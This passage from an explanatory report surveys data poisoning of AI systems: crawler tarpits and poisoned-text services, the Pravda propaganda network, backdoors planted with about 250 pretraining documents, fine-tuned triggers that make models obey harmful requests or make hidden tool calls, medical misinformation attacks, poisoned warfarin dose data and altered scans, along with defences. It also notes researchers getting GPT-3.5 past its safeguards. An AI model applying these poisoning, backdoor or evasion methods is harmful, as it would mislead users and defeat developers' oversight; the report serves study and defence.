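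Developers could remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the article. They could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and distrust user-submitted text that has just appeared. Because so many sites use WordPress, requiring an account to comment there, or limiting the number of comments, would block much of the text planted this way.

### Tools that feed crawlers bad text

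Some website owners already serve useless or false text to AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Reddit discussions about Nightshade, also followed the output of three tools that do this. Poison Fountain, a service released in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025, are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. When the researchers crawled their own copy of Iocaine, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests. On an ordinary site with similar pages, it ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

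The three tools produce very different material. Three annotators checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found errors in 68% of them, such as a news report about a nonexistent baseball team and a program with two branches swapped. Nepenthes picks each word according to what tends to follow the preceding words in a sample text, so its output sounds normal for a few words at a time but means nothing. Iocaine's pages contain little more than titles, strings of words and links.

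To find out whether crawlers had stored any of this, Zhang and colleagues identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had said were serving generated content. Common Crawl had saved output from three of them between January and June 2026, in 564 distinct documents. Nepenthes accounted for 495, a blogger's home-made tarpit for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. The researchers excluded another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because nobody had mentioned those sites on Reddit. All of these sites belong to the people who made the tools. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive, so the count is weak evidence of how widely other website owners use the tools or whether crawlers store what they serve.

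The researchers then ran the tools' output through the published pipelines used to build the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline text corpora. The figures are the share of documents that remained after processing.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
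| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than the average web page in two of the three pipelines, mainly because all three keep only English and most of the crawl is in other languages. When the filters removed it, it was usually because it looked like technical documentation, with too many "words" that contain no letters. They removed genuine documentation for the same reason.

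For code, Zhang and colleagues used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of faulty programs, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% afterwards. StarCoder2's developers collect code from repositories rather than web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach this pipeline only if someone uploaded it to a repository, which another tool, Slopinator, does automatically.

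Small changes in layout mattered more than whether the text made sense. Pages from the home-made tarpit survived FineWeb's pipeline 69.1% of the time. When the researchers made their own version of these pages with meaningless text, 91.9% survived. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% did.

They also looked for the tools' output in the published FineWeb corpus, which ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. They searched more than 443 million documents from two crawls and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". Common Crawl had saved 36 pages of the maze in those two crawls, and FineWeb's pipeline keeps about 3% of such pages, so the researchers expected to find about one.

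A single page of nonsense in a corpus of that size is very unlikely to harm a model, though Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test this. The page does show that text from a tool of this kind can get from a website into a published corpus. Finding more of it will be difficult because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request. None of the errors that the annotators confirmed appeared twice in 2,000 documents, so searching a corpus for a known error will not work. Developers can more easily exclude sites whose owners announce that they serve such text.

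### The Pravda network

Poison Fountain's developer says the service is meant to poison training data, but the purpose of the Pravda network is less certain. The network has about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of publishing original articles. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the output at more than three million articles a year. The organisation suspected the sites were made for machines because they were so awkward to read. It calls the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to change large language models' answers.

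*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes the best-known test, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of their answers. They identified the stories as false in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

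Other audits have produced very different numbers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots. Their *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* lists the questions and how often the answers referred to Pravda sites. Overall, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the network as a source in 2 of 30 queries, as reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found much higher rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned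 sites.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. GDI deliberately picked data voids, which are subjects on which mainstream outlets had published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids rather than to successful manipulation. However, the two explanations are compatible, because someone can deliberately create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable source has covered. None of these percentages measures how often chatbots repeat propaganda in ordinary use.

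They also don't show that Pravda's articles are in anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and a link to a Pravda page is good evidence that the chatbot did so. If an answer has no link, the chatbot may have found the claim in a search, or the model may have learned it in training. A model that learned the claim in training may have learned it from the Russian state media that Pravda copies. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the same audit as evidence about training data.

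The stories circulated between April 2022 and February 2025, according to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard published its results in March 2025, so the most recent stories were probably too new for the chatbots to have learned in training. A better test than comparing dates would be to ask the same questions with web search switched off, or to look for the network's domains in a public corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did for Nepenthes.

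Pravda may also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cite the network's sites. A claim with such a citation can look legitimate to other editors and stay in place for months, long enough to enter the snapshots without careful timing.

If chatbots find the articles through live search, their operators can block the sites at once, and GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to block. Blocking would come too late for articles already in a training corpus.

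## Pretraining corpora: how many poisoned documents change a model

A planted document that gets through the curation pipeline may still have little effect, because developers pretrain large language models on hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Attacks get harder as corpora grow if an attacker has to supply a fixed share of these tokens, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

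### The assumption of a fixed share

Early experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1%. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including 100 million written by the attacker. They then gave the models ordinary post-training on unpoisoned data, first example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers.

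Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private information) or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for all users, such as which of two printer brands it says is more reliable.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. With the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and without it they wrote as fluently as a clean model. The prompt-repeating backdoor and the false beliefs also survived. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger often made the model incoherent but did not make it less safe than a clean model.

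Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack and found that it still worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens. They considered even 0.1% realistic, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to attack, so Wikipedia alone could supply about 0.27%. Wikipedia's share of the more recent Dolma 3 is so much smaller that the same attack would supply only about 0.004%.

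Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. Comparing model sizes therefore could not show whether the rate or the number mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, making eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they did three runs with each of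 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was again gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To judge the result, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

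Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token 1%. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which they could see that the text had deteriorated.

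The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across sizes, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

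| Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, the fixed-share assumption overestimated the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs by a factor of about 600. The older results also fit a fixed count reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and the threshold in the newer experiments lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens.

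The same number of poisoned documents worked on models of the same size whether they were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text, a fourfold difference in clean text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean text they are trained on, but that cannot explain the result when model size is fixed.

These documents were long, however, whereas a planted web comment of 37 words is only about 50 tokens. The estimate of about 6,300 posted comments treats each one that reaches the corpus as a full document. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need to post more than 200,000 comments.

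### Why clean text may not dilute a trigger

In the crude spam filter, every legitimate email pulled the average back, so the attacker needed a fixed share of the emails. Nightshade similarly had to outweigh the clean pictures associated with a word. A rare trigger has almost no clean examples to outweigh. Ordinary text contains little or nothing about what should follow the trigger, which may be why another billion tokens of it do so little to weaken the backdoor.

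Souly and colleagues checked that the result held for more than gibberish by planting a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies throughout training. Souly's team took the copy from halfway through and continued training it on a mixture of clean text and passages that changed to German after the trigger. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned passages.

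The arrangement of the poison made some difference. A model updates its parameters once per batch of examples. When poisoned passages filled a large part of each batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In another test, the researchers trained copies of a model saved early, halfway and near the end of pretraining on batches that contained only poison. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, however much clean text they had already been trained on. Those four batches contained 4,096 passages, so the number needed is not always 250.

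Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule. With one backdoor, phrases that resembled the trigger soon stopped setting it off, while the real trigger lost its effect more gradually. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore be weaker by the end but also harder to find by accident.

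### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them and refuse otherwise. They increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. They fitted this curve to the results:

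$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is best read as a summary of the range they tested.

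They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, and reached a success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes of training set. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, mattered much more than the size of the training set. In a training set of 1,000, changing the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

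The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, a long run of clean examples afterwards almost completely removed the backdoor. An attacker who contributes to a shuffled dataset would not face this problem.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) separately supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning stays roughly fixed as the training set grows. It found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

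### More complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves left open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls, which are instructions to other software that the user does not see. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half of the training set. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples still predicted success better than their share of the data did, but the number needed was many times higher than in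 the other fine-tuning experiments. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs test a fixed count less strongly than the experiment with the hundredfold increase.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents using clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any size. With 2,500, it worked on between 0 and 1.4% of test prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

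Their results do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this behaviour. In one series with 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked on less than 1% of prompts in the smallest model, about 21% in the middle one and less than 1% in the largest, which also had the largest corpus. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in their main experiment gave widely different results.

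### Changing a model's opinion

Planting a false belief differs from planting a backdoor because the corpus already contains text on the subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this by training models on poisoned comments that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, Graf and colleagues planted 40 short questions and answers, repeated as often as the poisoning rate required. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers identical except for the swapped names. A clean model gave the answer favoring the attacker's company the higher probability a little over half the time.

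The experiments fixed the poisoning rate, rather than the number of poisoned documents, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. The rate alone did not determine the effect, since a rate of 0.001% moved the preference by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as much poison.

The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the poisoning rates can be converted into approximate counts. The table pairs models that trained on similar amounts of poisoned data, although their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten.

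| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million: +11.1 points |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| 5.2–6 million | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

The bottom two rows are not very informative because the effect levels off at about 20 points. The first row is consistent with a fixed number of poisoned documents having the same effect regardless of corpus size. In the second, clean text may dilute the effect somewhat, which would make sense for companies that the clean text also discusses. Model size changes along with the corpus in every row, so this is rough evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters for beliefs too.

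### Making the whole model worse

For an attacker who wants general damage, the available results are about the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. The increase followed an approximate power law in the poisoning rate $\rho$:

$$\Delta(\rho) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}(\rho)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\rho^{a}$$

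Here $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. A model with a single parameter $w$ suggests what value of $a$ to expect. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ on clean data and $(w-1)^2$ on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimizes $(1-\rho)w^2 + \rho(w-1)^2$, which gives $w = \rho$. The loss on clean data therefore rises from 0 to $\rho^2$, so reducing $\rho$ by a factor of 10 reduces the damage by a factor of 100. Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ is generally 2 when the loss changes smoothly enough near the clean solution.

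Their language models did not follow this rule. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The researchers suggest that rare but very informative examples are responsible. In their simplified model, the exponent depends on a number $q$, which is lower when extreme examples are more common. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the data and the number of parameters grow together, and $2 - 2/q$ if data is plentiful. With $q = 4$, a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate would reduce the damage about 5 times in the first case and 32 times in the second.

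It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models. The experiments also did not measure backdoors, so they neither support nor contradict the claim that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents.

### What post-training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the post-training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They ran only a simple simulation on the German backdoor, training the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer would not normally know. Safety training similarly targets compliance with harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor for such requests was the one that did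 not survive in the 2024 experiments.

Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning (further training on example conversations) removed more of the false preferences from larger models than from smaller ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Comments without question-and-answer labels, which are the hardest for a filter to recognise, left no measurable effect in the largest model. After tuning, the remaining shifts in the two largest models were 1 to 3 points and did not rise steadily with the amount of poison, so some may be noise.

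Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. At the same rate of 0.1%, their harmful-command backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, and the largest model was the most vulnerable. The most effective version worked on a small minority of prompts in the smallest model and on most prompts in the largest. The researchers suspect that larger models retain rare associations better.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different behaviours. Example conversations contain many ordinary questions and answers, which could push a model back towards neutral opinions, but they rarely contain the attacker's trigger. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that false preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The three studies also used different post-training data, and none of them varied the behaviour, the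 model size and the post-training separately, so it is unsafe to conclude from any one of them that larger models lose poisoned behaviour more or less easily.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in these experiments is small by current standards, and commercial developers train for longer. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full corpus for OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on the full corpus would use almost 300 tokens per parameter, compared with the 10 to 40 that Souly and colleagues tested.

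The trend up to 13 billion parameters doesn't suggest that more clean text would suddenly stop the gibberish attack, but the largest models are far bigger. Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of that stage on poisoning is unknown. It might weaken some backdoors, since they decay slowly under clean training.

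Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work at the end. This would measure the risk at full scale and give researchers known backdoors for testing detection methods.

### Filtering and detection

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to keep the number that get through below that. Suppose the attacker needs 250 in the corpus. If the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500, and if it catches 99%, 25,000. Planting 25,000 could be too much for someone who edits pages by hand, but perhaps not for someone with software that posts comments. A sensitive filter can also discard a lot of clean text. One that wrongly rejected 1% of a billion documents would discard 10 million to remove a few hundred poisoned ones.

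Existing curation filters are not designed to detect attacks. Zhang and colleagues expected that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish and a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful answers, but that false beliefs and repeated prompts would probably pass. They did not test this. Judging by Graf and colleagues' rewriting tests, rewriting the corpus with a language model would probably stop the gibberish attack as published but would do much less against false beliefs written in ordinary prose.

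Developers can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. Souly and colleagues survey several approaches, each with a weakness. Software can flag strange words in a user's input, but normal inputs contain strange words too. It can alter each input to try to break the trigger, but this fails if the trigger lies in the meaning rather than the wording. It can also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, or compare the model's internals with those of clean models. Retraining on clean examples may remove the backdoor, but this can fail in large models.

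Defenders who monitor an agent's actions don't need to know the backdoor's trigger. *SilentCall* reports a detector that caught every hidden tool call in a test of about 10,000 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The test covered one kind of backdoor planted in fine-tuning, and the detector would still raise many false alarms for an agent that makes thousands of calls a day. Hu and colleagues also favour checks when the agent acts, such as limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks can stop a harmful command even if poison in the corpus survived post-training, but they offer little protection against a chatbot that has learned a false claim.

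## Medical text and patient records

False claims in training data are more dangerous in medicine than in many other subjects, because a chatbot that learns one about a drug could injure someone. Medical AI learns partly from public text, some of which anyone can write, and partly from hospital records and scans. Few people can add to a hospital's data, but privacy law also limits who can inspect it for planted examples.

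### Fake articles in The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The researchers sorted its 22 parts by whether anyone properly checks their content, and classed seven as vulnerable: Common Crawl, OpenWebText, GitHub, StackExchange, Hacker News, film subtitles and YouTube subtitles. Most of the medical content comes from PubMed abstracts and full papers, two parts they considered stable. But the vulnerable parts supply 27.4% of the medical concepts, according to a summary by the software company Amplyfi. The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable despite the risk of well-timed edits, so a stricter definition would give a higher figure.

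The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write the false articles, which were meant to read like real medical papers but give advice that contradicts accepted practice. They got past the model's safeguards by saying, truthfully, that the articles would help them study misinformation. They generated 50,000 articles, 5,000 per medical term, for less than $100.

NYU Langone Health, where the project's leader works, describes how an attacker could hide such articles in invisible code on web pages. The researchers skipped this step and added the articles directly to their own models' training data, so the results do not show how many would get past a crawler and a curation pipeline.

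In the first tests, the fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens of models with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers then lowered the share in models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. This is eight times as many documents as the 250 needed for the gibberish backdoor, perhaps because the corpus already contains a lot of accurate text about vaccines.

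People judged the harm by reading the models' completions of short openings. Six of the ten vaccine openings were about risks, dangers or side effects, which invite the claims the attacker planted. The clean model received the same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see harmful answers.

### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, as *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, also notes. The benchmarks included 1,273 questions based on medical licensing exams and 4,183 from Indian entrance exams. Most of these questions had nothing to do with the false articles, because they range across medicine and the attacker targeted only a few topics. Another benchmark, PubMedQA, supplies a research abstract with each question, so a model can answer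 from the abstract rather than from what it learned in training. Models this small probably also guess at many exam questions, which would hide a slight loss of knowledge.

Alber and colleagues tried three ways of repairing poisoned models. They told the models to follow the best medical evidence, gave them a relevant PubMed abstract before each answer, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harm. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two methods might work better on a finished chatbot. The test of the second method also used only nine different abstracts.

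### Checking answers against known facts

The researchers' own defence checks the model's answers without changing the model. It uses a knowledge graph, a list of facts that each link two concepts by a relation, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. The graph held 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into claims of the same form. A smaller model then matches each claim to the closest concepts and relation in the graph, and the software flags the claim if the graph contains no such fact. For negative claims, the software reverses its verdict. It accepts "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke" is not in the graph.

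The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, most answers would be harmless. If 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful, a check with these error rates would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 560 others. The 91.9% figure alone therefore greatly overstates how close the defence is to practical use, although a better model might write passages that set off fewer false alarms.

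### How planted rows move a fitted line

Patient records are often rows of numbers and categories rather than text. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each field of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Training chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^{\top}x_i + b - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

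Here $x_i$ contains the fields of record $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct number for that record, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last term, which some versions leave out, penalises large weights. Because the errors are squared, one record far from the line can affect the fit more than several records close to it.

Suppose a single score predicts a drug dose. Five patients have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each patient's correct dose equals their score. An attacker adds one row with a score of 1 and a dose of 0. The best-fit line changes from "dose = score" to "dose = 0.125 + 0.5 × score", so the patient with the highest score gets a dose of 0.625 instead of 1.

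The planted row lies at a corner of the allowed range, as Jagielski and colleagues found the most effective rows usually do. Their faster attack generates rows with the same averages and correlations as the real data, moves each field to the nearer end of its range, and sets the dose to whichever extreme gives the larger error. A slower and usually stronger attack copies real rows, gives them opposite doses, then adjusts the fields and doses by following the gradient.

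### The warfarin experiment

They tested the slower attack on a public dataset of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow range of safe doses. The model predicts a weekly dose from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines. They used 1,400 records and trained on a third of them, so a poisoning rate of 20% meant roughly 100 planted rows. The table shows how much the predicted doses changed for two common kinds of regression, which differ in how they penalise large weights.

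| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

A change of more than 100% must be an increase unless the model predicts a negative dose. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. An increase of 139% would raise it to about 72 mg, which is higher than the dose the clean model predicted for at least nine in ten patients. With a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by about 75% or more.

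False patient records designed on a different sample of patients did at least as much damage to the warfarin models as those designed on the hospital's own records, so the attacker did not need access to the hospital's data. But the attacker would still have to get dozens of false records into the training set, and a doctor might question a dose that was more than double the usual one.

### Why rows of numbers are harder to hide in

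An attacker can change thousands of pixels in a picture by amounts too small to see. A warfarin patient's record has only 67 fields, some of which hold categories such as gene variants, so many values cannot be changed slightly. To shift the regression line, the attacker also has to add records that don't fit the real pattern, so their doses differ greatly from those the clean model would predict.

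That gap shrinks once the model has trained on the row. In the five-patient example, the planted dose is 1 away from the original line but only 0.625 away from the new one, while the genuine patient with the same score now appears wrong by 0.375. If many planted rows shift the line in the same direction, the genuine rows can look like the outliers. Each value in a planted row may also be ordinary on its own.

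This helps explain why standard methods for handling outliers did badly. Huber regression gives large errors less weight than squaring does, and RANSAC fits lines to random samples of the data and selects one that leaves few outliers. On a dataset of house prices, the attack raised ridge regression's error about 60-fold. Under the attack, Huber regression's error was more than three times ridge regression's, while RANSAC reduced the error to 4.66 times the clean model's. Nelson and colleagues' test for SpamBayes, which rejects an example if adding it increases the errors too much, also failed, because each planted row does little damage by itself.

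Jagielski and colleagues' own method, TRIM, worked much better. It looks for the $n$ rows that fit a single line best, where $n$ is the number of genuine rows:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I}\; L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and the constant, and $D^I$ is the chosen set of rows. TRIM fits a line to $n$ random rows, picks the $n$ rows closest to that line, fits a new line to them, and repeats the last two steps until the loss stops changing. For ridge and LASSO regression, it kept the error within 1% of the clean model's on all three datasets tested.

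In the five-patient example, TRIM removes the planted row for five of the six possible starting sets. If the starting set leaves out the genuine patient with a score of 1, TRIM arrives at "dose = 0.2 + 0.2 × score" and permanently excludes that patient. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies only to the best possible choice of rows, which TRIM does not always find. TRIM also requires the number of rows the attacker planted.

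A later study, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), repeated the warfarin test with only 2% planted rows. The planted rows still reduced the number of patients who received an acceptable dose, and a defence called iTrim prevented much of the harm.

### Altered scans

Medical images are open to the same evasion attacks as other images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked each classifier with changes too small to see, computed by projected gradient descent, and with a visible patch designed to work on any image. The table gives accuracy on the altered images.

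| Images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, attacker has a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker has a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The substitute models had the same structure as the target, so an attacker who didn't know that structure might do worse. Finlayson and colleagues argue that attackers could often guess the structure of a medical system, because most successful ones adapt one of a few ready-made networks. Scans are also taken from standard positions, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with the changing angles and light that make road signs difficult to attack.

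It is less clear who would want to do this, but Finlayson and colleagues think the most likely motive is money. They cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, and suggest that if insurers required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis, a similar doctor could alter borderline images to get paid. A drug company could make tumours appear to shrink in a trial, and an insurer could hide disease to avoid paying for surgery. Eykholt and colleagues object that attackers must first gain access, but this objection is weaker here because a clinic takes its own scans.

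But these schemes make sense only if a payment or approval depends on the software's output. Otherwise, the fraudster has to deceive a doctor too. *Jekyll* (2021) therefore proposes visible changes to scans that mislead both the doctor and the model. The fraudster could also submit a real scan from a sick patient, although Finlayson and colleagues point out that an insurer could detect this because scans are often as distinctive as fingerprints.

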